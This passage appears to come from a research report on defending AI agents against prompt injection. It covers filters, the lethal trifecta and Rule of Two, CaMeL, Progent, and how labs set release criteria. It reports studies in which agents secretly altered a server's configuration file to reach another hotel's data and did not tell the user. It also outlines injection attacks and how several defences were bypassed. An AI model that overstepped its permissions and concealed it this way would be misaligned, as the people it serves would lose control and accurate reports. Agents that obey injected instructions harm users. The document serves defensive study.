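Filters also flag harmless content by mistake, which can make an agent much less useful. Ma and colleagues measured this by running agents on ordinary tasks without attacks. The filter PIGuard deletes every sentence it classifies as an injected instruction. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, it reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

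The agent was still unsafe with the filter, because adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. That is a higher rate than the fixed attack achieved against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no filter. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have given up more than a third of the agent's usefulness and believed that the problem was solved.

PIGuard roughly halved the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, from 52.4% to 28.0%. Whether that protection justifies losing some harmless text to the filter depends on the agent's job. An email assistant that misses ordinary requests such as "please send me the file" will soon annoy its user, who may turn the filter off.

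False alarms do less harm with other filters. When auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks an action, for example, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic also reduced false alarms by running the classifier in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks only what the first flagged.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
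|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In defence in depth, any one layer can stop an attack, but this safeguard blocks an action only if both stages agree, so adding the second stage made it weaker. Anthropic accepted more missed actions to cut false alarms from 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. The share of actions wrongly allowed was measured on only 52 real cases, so the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

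Filters against misuse cause similar problems for people who aren't attacking anything. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out, a journalist found that asking it "What is protein?" made an older model take over. The next day, Fable 5 answered it normally.

These drawbacks have shrunk a lot. Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, while the current system adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

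## Can limits on what the agent may do make a successful attack tolerable?

Filters and approval requests reduce the number of attacks that succeed. A developer can also assume that some will succeed and limit what a hijacked agent can do. The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

Willison takes the assumption furthest, treating the attacker as controlling everything a model does after it reads the attacker's text, including which tools it uses. This is too pessimistic as a prediction, because current models resist most injections, but it is useful for design. If even a fully hijacked agent can't do serious harm, the developer doesn't have to rely on an attack success rate that may be out of date in two months.

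### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails even if the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

The email assistant has all three, since it reads the whole mailbox, anyone can write to it, and it can write to anyone. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data in less obvious ways, by loading an image from the web or giving the user a link to click. So removing the assistant's send function is not enough unless the developer closes these routes too.

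Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's, because it includes actions such as deleting files. If an agent needs all three, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

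Meta's main example is also an email assistant. It suggests three ways to satisfy the rule, each with its own problems:

| Property removed | What the assistant does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads email only from senders the user trusts | She has to read mail from new contacts herself, and an attacker may take over a friend's account |
| Private data | Works without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | It can't summarise her mailbox |
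| Free communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft | She may approve without reading, and a message to a trusted recipient can still do harm |

The last option inconveniences the user least, but a list of trusted recipients wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas, because the letter went to a chief executive, who would be on almost anyone's list.

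The rule also applies to one session at a time, but many assistants keep a memory between sessions. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues warn in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) that an agent may later retrieve a malicious instruction from its memory as trusted guidance. An assistant could obey the rule in every session and still carry an attacker's text from a session where it can't send email into one where it can.

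Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the rule's second property covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can only change things in places that don't matter, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

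Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent, but the developer now has to know which systems matter, and that can be hard to tell. Cline's developers could easily have thought that their bug-sorting agent lacked the second property, because it could reach the publishing credentials only indirectly.

### Separating the plan from the data

Both rules treat the agent as a single unit that either has a property or doesn't. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the agent into parts with different permissions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

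Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the notes from Tuesday's meeting and send them to her colleague Priya. With CaMeL, the assistant would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
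3. When the program needs something read, the interpreter passes it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a summary, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags each stored value with its source and with who may read it. Anything made from that value keeps the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules. One rule might be that private data can't go to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

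If the notes contain an instruction to forward her tax documents, the quarantined model may well follow it, but the model can only return a bad summary. The program has no step that opens the tax documents, and nothing in the notes can add one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine which actions are possible. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, for example whether the agent adds a meeting to the calendar, but it can't create new branches. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack.

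The tags are needed because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. If the program takes Priya's address from an email, whoever wrote that email can supply a different address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the plan, and the tags protect the data that passes through it.

However, the tags help only if someone has written the right rules. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Before sending a message, the program checks that the subject and body are trusted, but it doesn't check the address, which is correctly tagged as untrusted. A developer who also cares where the message goes needs to add a rule for the address.

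### What CaMeL doesn't prevent

CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting text that the user reads. A malicious email can still make a summary false or cause it to leave out a deadline. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers say explicitly that they did not try to prevent this. They also demonstrated two ways in which private information can leak indirectly, through how the program behaves rather than what it sends.

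The design also treats the user's own words as trusted, so if someone tricks her into pasting an attacker's text into her request, the planning model will read it.

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database made the system email the applicants' data to an outside address as well.

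The first two agents had treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator included that text in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request because it came from its "user". Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with the new channels. Using CaMeL separately in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but it no longer provided the guarantee.

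### What it costs in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that, on the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks under attack, while one without it completed 84%. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The agent with CaMeL processed almost three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

How much usefulness an agent loses under this design depends heavily on the task. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simplified version, with a planner and a reader but no tags, on a small model that summarised web pages. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and the agent produced a usable summary for nine of ten harmless pages. The paper describes this as a favourable case, because the agent never had to change its plan in response to what it read.

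*The Framing Gap* adds that CaMeL's developers report substantially larger losses on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. A developer therefore can't assume the loss will always be seven percentage points.

The hardest tasks for CaMeL are those where the user delegates the decision. If she asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's email says, the planning model can't write the program in advance because it isn't allowed to read the email. The assistant can ask her to approve each step, but then the protection depends on her paying attention.

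Better models should reduce some of these drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. This makes sense if weaker models write worse programs. But even a more capable model can't base its plan on the contents of an email it hasn't read.

### Checking each action against rules

Unlike CaMeL, which requires developers to rebuild their agent, a design called Progent can be added to an existing one. Progent checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions and blocks any call the list doesn't allow. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task.

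In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent withstands an attacker who knows about it. They argue that researchers have tested most defences of this type only against fixed attacks, which is how many filters came to look much stronger than they were. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, on eight tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo. Their adaptive attack tried to persuade the model that writes the list to permit a harmful action. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

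| Part of the test | Attacks that succeeded: no defence → Progent → Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence → Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% → 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% → 10.8% → 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% → 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% → 4.2% → 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent stopped most attacks. The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one, but it may have been a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the harmful action sound routine to one model also made the other less likely to carry it out. They tried only one adaptive approach and did not test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal using only permitted actions, which seem the most likely to get past a list of permissions.

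With Progent, the agent completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In office work, Progent halved the number of completed tasks without preventing any attacks, because none had succeeded without it. In banking, it prevented most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. A stronger model might write better lists, so these figures don't show how much Progent would hinder a current agent.

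Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on this approach, so they have an interest in a good result. However, they report the drawbacks and limits plainly.

### Removing the choice from the agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in hotel software. Many hotels share one database, and a manager may have access to several hotels while working on only one. Usually, the agent names a hotel and the server checks that the manager has access to it. An attacker who hijacks the agent can therefore reach every hotel the manager can.

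Baig and colleagues compared three versions of the tool in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In the first, the agent named the hotel. In the second, the tool had no field for a hotel, and the server identified the hotel from the session. The third added an instruction to the first version never to retrieve data about another hotel.

In some trials, the user asked the agent to compare the figures with those of another hotel, which is an ordinary business request. With the first version, the agent retrieved the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server never refused. Whether this counts as a breach is debatable, because the user made the request and had access to both hotels. But it does show that checking the user's access won't keep an agent to its current task.

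Other trials used obvious injections, either a fake official order or an instruction hidden in a guest's record. These are the results for the first version of the tool, leaving out two very small models with few trials:

| Model | Obeyed the fake order | Obeyed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
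| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

OpenAI's older model always obeyed the fake order, and its newer ones never did. The comparison is imperfect because the older model is small and reached the tool in a different way. Still, a company could change its risk a great deal by switching models, even if it left its own software the same. Resistance to one kind of request also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Opus 5 refused every obvious injection but carried out the business request in all 18 of its trials.

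The instruction in the third version worked well. No agent retrieved another hotel's data in 33 trials with the business request, which puts the upper bound on the retrieval rate at about 10%. That result reflects how these models behave and could change with the next release. The second version's protection didn't depend on the model, because the agent had no way to express the request through the tool.

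The second version had a different weakness. In 12 of 56 trials with the business request, the agent got the other hotel's data anyway, by changing or replacing the file the server used to determine which hotel it was working for. Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini, and none told the user what it had done. The researchers' first detection method caught only five of the 12.

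The file was part of the experiment. In the real system, the list of hotels is in a cryptographically signed token that the agent can't forge, and in the researchers' tests the server rejected every request whose token was missing, altered or unsigned. But an agent that can run commands or edit files may be able to change the settings a tool relies on, and then limits on that tool do little.

Most of the researchers work for the company that runs the hotel system, and they studied only that system. They acknowledge that it applies the limits in the application, not in the database, so any code that bypasses the application can read every hotel's data. They also found that applying the limits only to the main table isn't enough. In one case, about 16% of records linked to a record belonging to another hotel, so a careless query could have revealed the names and phone numbers of that hotel's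 guests.

The same approach could work for parts of the email assistant's job. A tool that sends the morning summary doesn't need a recipient field, because the summary always goes to the user. A hijacked assistant could fill the summary with nonsense, but couldn't use that tool to send her passport scan to a stranger.

### What products do by default

Few products seem to have limits this strict. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents in June and found the lethal trifecta in 98 of them. They also divided the agents by how exposed they are to attack and how strong their defences are:

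| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Large attack surface | 11% | 40% |
| Small attack surface | 33% | 16% |

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* counts only agents with strong defences and a larger attack surface as passing, but a cautious buyer might want the 33% with strong defences and a small attack surface. In total, 44% had strong defences, though the threshold for "strong" is fairly low, at 7 points out of 15.

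Adversa AI, a company that specialises in security for AI agents, led the project behind the review, and all three authors are affiliated with the company. The company benefits if buyers think that most agents are unsafe as shipped. Help Net Security describes the authors as independent researchers, and the review describes itself as vendor-neutral. People from NIST, Cisco, CrowdStrike and other organisations also contributed.

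This review scored the agents from public documents, without attacking them. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated system of AI models collected the documents, scored each agent and checked the scores. People reviewed the results that the system flagged and approved the final list. The scores therefore describe what is publicly known about an agent's design, and two agents with the same score could differ a lot in how often attacks succeed.

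The 98% figure is based on what agents can do, regardless of the protections around them. An email assistant that asks before sending every message would still have the trifecta. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the review's claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. The choice of products also affects the figure, because the reviewers left out chat-only products, which are less likely to have all three properties.

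The 11% figure may be too low. An agent's defences score at most 1 out of 3 in any category without technical documentation, and the top score requires public evidence such as independent research or public code. Defences that a company keeps secret therefore score low. Published vulnerabilities also increase an agent's attack surface score, so a product that many researchers have examined can look worse than one that nobody has studied.

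The scores cover only default settings, and Neelou and colleagues found that customers usually have to put together the safe configuration themselves. That finding is more useful to a developer than either percentage, because many users will never turn on optional limits.

### Which agents can work within limits

Limits work best when the developer knows the steps of a task before the agent reads anything untrusted. Willison describes a design for an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. A malicious file could affect whether it was sent to accounts, but it couldn't affect the other files or change where they go.

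Customer service is another good candidate for such limits. If the server gives the agent only the records of the customer it is talking to, a customer who hijacks the agent can see only his own records. He might still get it to issue a refund he isn't owed, so the developer would need a separate limit on payments.

Other agents can stay mostly useful if the developer removes one property. OpenAI lets users run the agent in Atlas without access to their accounts, and it can still do much of the research people want from the web. A coding agent can work without credentials on an isolated copy of a project. A person can then review the result and make one important decision, whether it goes live, instead of many small ones.

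Limits reduce an agent's usefulness most when its job is to decide what to do from what it reads. Examples include a browser agent that manages someone's accounts and a coding agent that fixes publicly reported bugs and releases the new version itself. Meta acknowledges that some of the uses people most want don't fit its rule, especially agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. A developer can give such an agent a narrower job or accept that a successful attack may do serious harm.

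Within strict limits, the email assistant can summarise, sort and write drafts, and send messages the user has asked for to people she has named. An attacker could still distort a summary, which might make her miss a deadline but wouldn't give anyone her passport scan. If she wants it to answer strangers by itself, using anything in her mailbox, permissions can't do much to protect her, because that job requires all three parts of the trifecta.

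## What release criteria have companies used, and what thresholds have been proposed?

A developer who can't remove any part of the trifecta has to decide how much risk to accept. One way is to set a release criterion, a condition fixed in advance that the agent must meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released browser agents, but neither said beforehand what attack success rate would be low enough.

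### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic started with a small pilot in late August 2025, giving a browser extension then called Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers on Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. The extension reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that in a test with 123 cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

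Both rates came from an experimental "autonomous mode", in which the agent asked for permission less often. With that mode off, the agent asked before it published, bought anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial, adult and piracy sites, and looked for testers whose work wasn't sensitive. So the company accepted an attack success rate of about one in nine, but only for a small group of volunteers and with some of the most damaging actions blocked. Willison credited the company for spending most of the announcement on the risks.

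Anthropic then widened access in steps. The dates up to December come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who had access | New freedom for the agent | Attack success rate published, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Keeps working when the user switches tabs | None |
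| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Works across several tabs | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Runs on a schedule, and carries out an approved plan without asking again | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, still as a beta | Repeats tasks that the user has recorded | None |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, general release | Acts without approval if a classifier finds that the action matches the request | 0% for three models, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

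The published rates come from different tests, but the improvement by November was clear when Anthropic ran the old and new versions against the same automated attacker. The attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Anthropic still wrote that a rate of 1% "represents meaningful risk". The 1.4% rate applied only to customers who chose Opus 4.5. The rate was 2.4% for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the default in October.

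More people can be harmed at a lower attack success rate if the number of users grows faster than the rate falls. Suppose each user faces one attack. At 10.7%, 107 of the 1,000 pilot users would be harmed, while at 1.4%, 140 of 10,000 users would be. The November version was released to every Max subscriber.

Anthropic also used the improvement to give the agent more autonomy. By August 2026, it no longer needed approval for each action. It still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Companies on the Enterprise plan have to turn the extension on themselves and can limit it to approved sites.

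Anthropic announced only one condition in advance, saying in its pilot post that it wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. The November rates arguably met that condition, but almost any large improvement would have. By then, Anthropic could justify the release by citing the rates, the new safeguards or the lessons from real users, and it never said which of these would have stopped the release if inadequate.

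### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser for Mac on 21 October 2025. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use the browser, but only Plus, Pro and Business customers got its agent, which OpenAI called a preview. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other programs and files on the computer. On sensitive sites such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it in logged-out mode, where it had no access to their accounts.

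In its launch post for Atlas, OpenAI gave no attack success rate and admitted that the safeguards would not stop every attack. For details, it referred readers to a July report on ChatGPT agent, the slightly different product on which the Atlas agent was based. In July, OpenAI had turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers couldn't steal data from it, but Atlas came with memory built in, and its agent could also draw on the user's browsing history.

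The day after ChatGPT Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described its protections in more detail and recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, liked logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. He also tested the requirement that users watch the agent work. On both GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

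OpenAI says it spent thousands of hours attacking the agent in Atlas before launch. Within two days of launch, Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media were demonstrating attacks on Atlas.

From then on, OpenAI relied on finding and fixing attacks quickly. The automated attacker behind the December update was a language model that OpenAI had trained to hijack the agent. Before settling on an attack, it could try a draft in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning about it, which outsiders can't do. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked and used them to improve the other safeguards. It can do the same with attacks it detects in real use. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, but OpenAI didn't publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update. It also didn't say what success rate would make it switch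 the agent off while it worked on a fix.

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, which it scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, and moved its agent into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. It did this for commercial reasons. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI had found it hard to get people to change browsers. The replacement has fewer limits in at least one respect, since OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advertises support for downloads.

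OpenAI has since published attack success rates for its newer models, without stating what rate would be low enough for release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% of the time against the smaller Luna in the company's own tests.

OpenAI sets thresholds for other dangers, but the prompt injection section of its July report has none. In that report, OpenAI defined "High" biological capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and it turned on extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that level of capability.

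### A fixed ceiling

The simplest release criterion is a maximum attack success rate. Willison, who doesn't sell an agent, comes closest to naming one. In June 2025 he called catching 95% of attacks a failing grade, and by October he said the same of 99%. Taken literally, that means fewer than 1% of attacks can succeed. By that standard, Claude in Chrome would have failed in November 2025 and passed in August 2026.

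Willison expects a motivated attacker to find any gap that remains. By that reasoning, an attack success rate of 0.3% would also be too high, at least for an agent that can do serious damage, so he isn't really proposing a ceiling.

A ceiling on the attack success rate is easy to check and hard to dispute afterwards, unlike "much closer to zero". Its main weakness is that it ignores how severe each successful attack is. It also has no clear meaning until someone specifies the attacks.

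### No worse than the previous version

A developer can require each version to resist attacks at least as well as the last, instead of setting a maximum attack success rate. Anthropic made a similar comparison in the pilot post, noting that the 11.2% attack success rate was lower than that of its existing tool for controlling a computer.

OpenAI's July report shows how such a rule could have blocked a release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with Operator o3, an earlier browser agent, on three tests. The rates below are the shares of cases in which the model failed to resist, without any other safeguards:

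| Test | Operator o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 11% | 5% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 20% | 22% |
| Not fetching private data and then leaking it | 25% | 33% |

The new agent did better on the first test but worse on the other two, which were about stolen data. A strict rule would have required OpenAI to hold the agent back or show that the other safeguards compensated for the worse results. OpenAI released it with extra safeguards and didn't publish a rate for the whole product.

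Small differences are a problem for this rule. In Anthropic's November test, attacks on Haiku 4.5 with the old safeguards succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5, which Haiku had replaced as the default. With 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, that gap could easily be chance. But small differences can add up if the developer ignores them. An agent that gets half a percentage point worse with each version will be five points worse after ten versions.

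Comparing a new version's attack success rate with its predecessor's is also misleading if the new version can do more. OpenAI acknowledged that an attack on ChatGPT agent could have a greater impact than one on its earlier products, because the agent had more tools at once. An agent that can access the user's files as well as her browser is more dangerous than a predecessor that could access only her browser, even if attacks on both succeed at the same rate.

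### No severe actions, and a budget for the rest

Another approach is to list the actions an attacker must never be able to make the agent take, and tolerate some rate of lesser harm. Anthropic reasoned roughly like this when it released Claude in Chrome to everyone. Attacks on Fable 5 still succeeded 0.3% of the time, but only in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic didn't say whether a single successful attack in a severe scenario would have delayed the release.

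OpenAI's July report also separates critical actions from others. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rates for critical actions were higher, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These results come from the part of the report about the agent's own mistakes, not about attacks. The resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas was surely a high-stakes message, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked before sending it. A developer who uses this criterion should therefore measure severe actions while the agent is under attack.

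Testing can't establish that the attack success rate is zero, since even 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks would be consistent with a rate of about one in 1,000. Someone also has to decide what counts as severe. If the developer decides after seeing the results, it will be tempted to classify the remaining successful attacks as minor.

Still, this criterion comes closer than a ceiling to what users care about, and a developer can meet part of it by removing permissions.

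### Limits by setting, attempts and effort

A developer could set a separate limit for each setting, because the overall attack success rate can be low even when attacks often succeed in one setting. Anthropic's pilot did a crude version of this by letting the agent use most sites but not those for financial services. The test results also varied by setting. New safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a small set of attacks designed for browsers, but the rate on the main test was still 11.2%.

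The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, proposes a more general version. In July 2026, it commented on draft guidance for banks from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* recommends that a bank approve an agent only for a defined "operating envelope", which lists the tasks, data, tools, users and limits that the approval covers. If the bank changes the model, the permissions or the connected tools, it should reassess whatever the change affects. By that standard, Anthropic would have needed at least two reassessments in autumn 2025, when it changed the default model in Claude in Chrome twice in just over two weeks.

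AIUC sets no numerical limits on attack success rates and leaves the bank to choose its own acceptance criteria. A developer could, for instance, allow a success rate of 0.5% for a single attempt and 5% within 15 attempts. Opus 5 would have met both limits on Gray Swan's September benchmark, where the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. In that month's browser test, it would have failed without safeguards, when 2.09% of attempts succeeded, but passed with them.

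The more limits there are, the more likely an agent is to miss one by chance. With 20 settings and a 5% chance of this happening in each, an acceptable agent would fail in at least one 64% of the time. The developer will then want to rerun the failed tests or merge the settings, and both can hide a real weakness.

A release criterion can also set a minimum for how much effort a successful attack takes. OpenAI says it wants to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", but it hasn't given a threshold. A concrete criterion might be that skilled testers find no severe attack within a set number of hours.

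Testers of Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, which shows how much such a criterion could establish. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one in 570 hours. But many people may try after release. A hundred equally skilled outsiders working full time would put in 4,000 hours in a week, and at one jailbreak per 570 hours they would find about seven.

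The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But attacks take less effort over time. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as its models do, and outsiders will have better models too. A criterion based on hours of work should specify what tools the attackers had, and the developer should repeat the test when better tools come out.

### Certification and insurance

A company that buys an agent often can't test it properly, so it may prefer to rely on a certificate. AIUC sells one called AIUC-1. Outside auditors check the agent's safeguards. AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue the certificate.

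The July 2026 version of the standard calls for tests against prompt injections and jailbreaks at least every three months. The company must keep records, assign someone to fix the problems the tests find, and set deadlines based on severity. The standard also recommends limits on how often an agent can act and how much money it can move, and it makes human approval for sensitive actions optional.

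The published requirement for these tests sets no maximum attack success rate. An agent that let one attack in ten succeed could apparently meet the requirement as written if its developer tested it on time and worked on the failures. AIUC may be stricter when it reviews the results, but a buyer can't tell from the requirement. The certificate is therefore better evidence that a company has a process for finding and fixing weaknesses than that few attacks succeed.

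AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace a bank's own judgement. It also warned that many banks may be wrong in the same way if they all depend on a few certifiers or testing methods. AIUC disclosed that it benefits commercially when companies pay for outside assurance.

AIUC's position is also awkward because it helps prepare the agents that it tests and certifies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC first helps the applicant fix any gaps, then runs the technical tests, and an outside auditor makes the final assessment. The auditor provides some independence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, thinks that a new certificate is only a claim until it has held up under scrutiny.

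Insurance could make the tests stricter. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are retreating from voluntary commitments. He sees insurance as a third option, because an insurer that has to pay for failures will want to prevent them. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on whoever runs the tests losing money when the tests are too lenient.

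The voice AI company ElevenLabs has insurance for its agents on this basis. AINews reports that the company's platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions. A customer can learn very little from the number of tests without the number of failures.

An insurer's price would combine likelihood and damage, which a success rate doesn't. Suppose one in 10,000 users of an email assistant loses a mailbox each year, and each loss costs $5,000 in compensation. The expected cost is 50 cents per user a year, which is easy to insure. If one attack could work on all 10,000 users at once, the insurer might have to pay $50 million within a week, so it would probably charge much more or cap the payout. A high price would be a useful warning to the developer, but insurance can only compensate users after a leak, since the leak can't be undone.

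### One agent, two verdicts

Suppose a shoe shop has an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent can give refunds of up to $50 and export the customer list. Testers make 1,000 attempts to hijack it, and four succeed. Three lead to undeserved refunds, and in the fourth the agent sends the attacker the names and addresses of 80,000 customers.

If the shop allows up to 1% of attacks to succeed, it can release the agent, because 0.4% do. If it instead allows no data theft and a success rate of up to 5% for less harmful attacks, it can't release the agent, because some of the successful attacks steal data.

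Suppose the shop then removes the export function and switches to a cheaper model. Now 30 attempts succeed, all for refunds. The 3% success rate exceeds the 1% ceiling, but the agent meets the other criterion.

The second agent is clearly the better one to release, even though attackers fool it more than seven times as often. Its 30 failures cost the shop at most $1,500, while the first agent's one serious failure exposed 80,000 people who had no say in the matter. The shop would still need a daily limit on refunds, because attackers can send emails almost for free and, at a 3% success rate, each attempt is worth up to $1.50 to them on average.

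### Passing with weak attacks

Any threshold for the attack success rate gives companies a reason to test with attacks that fail. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* shows how much the choice of attacks can change the rate. In August 2026, the company retested Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards the model had in November 2025, when Anthropic reported a success rate of 1.4%. Newer attacks by professional red teamers succeeded 16.7% of the time.

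The two tests also differed in whether the model reasoned before acting, which it did only in the later one, and in how Anthropic judged success. But the change in attacks probably explains most of the difference in results. In November the safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, but against the newer attacks they reduced it only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

No attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. If Anthropic had promised in 2025 to keep the attack success rate below 2%, it could have kept that promise by continuing to use that test. Instead, it retired the test and voluntarily published a less favorable figure of 16.7%.

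A test can also become easier unintentionally, because Anthropic adds each attack that works on a current model to a library and trains later models on that library.

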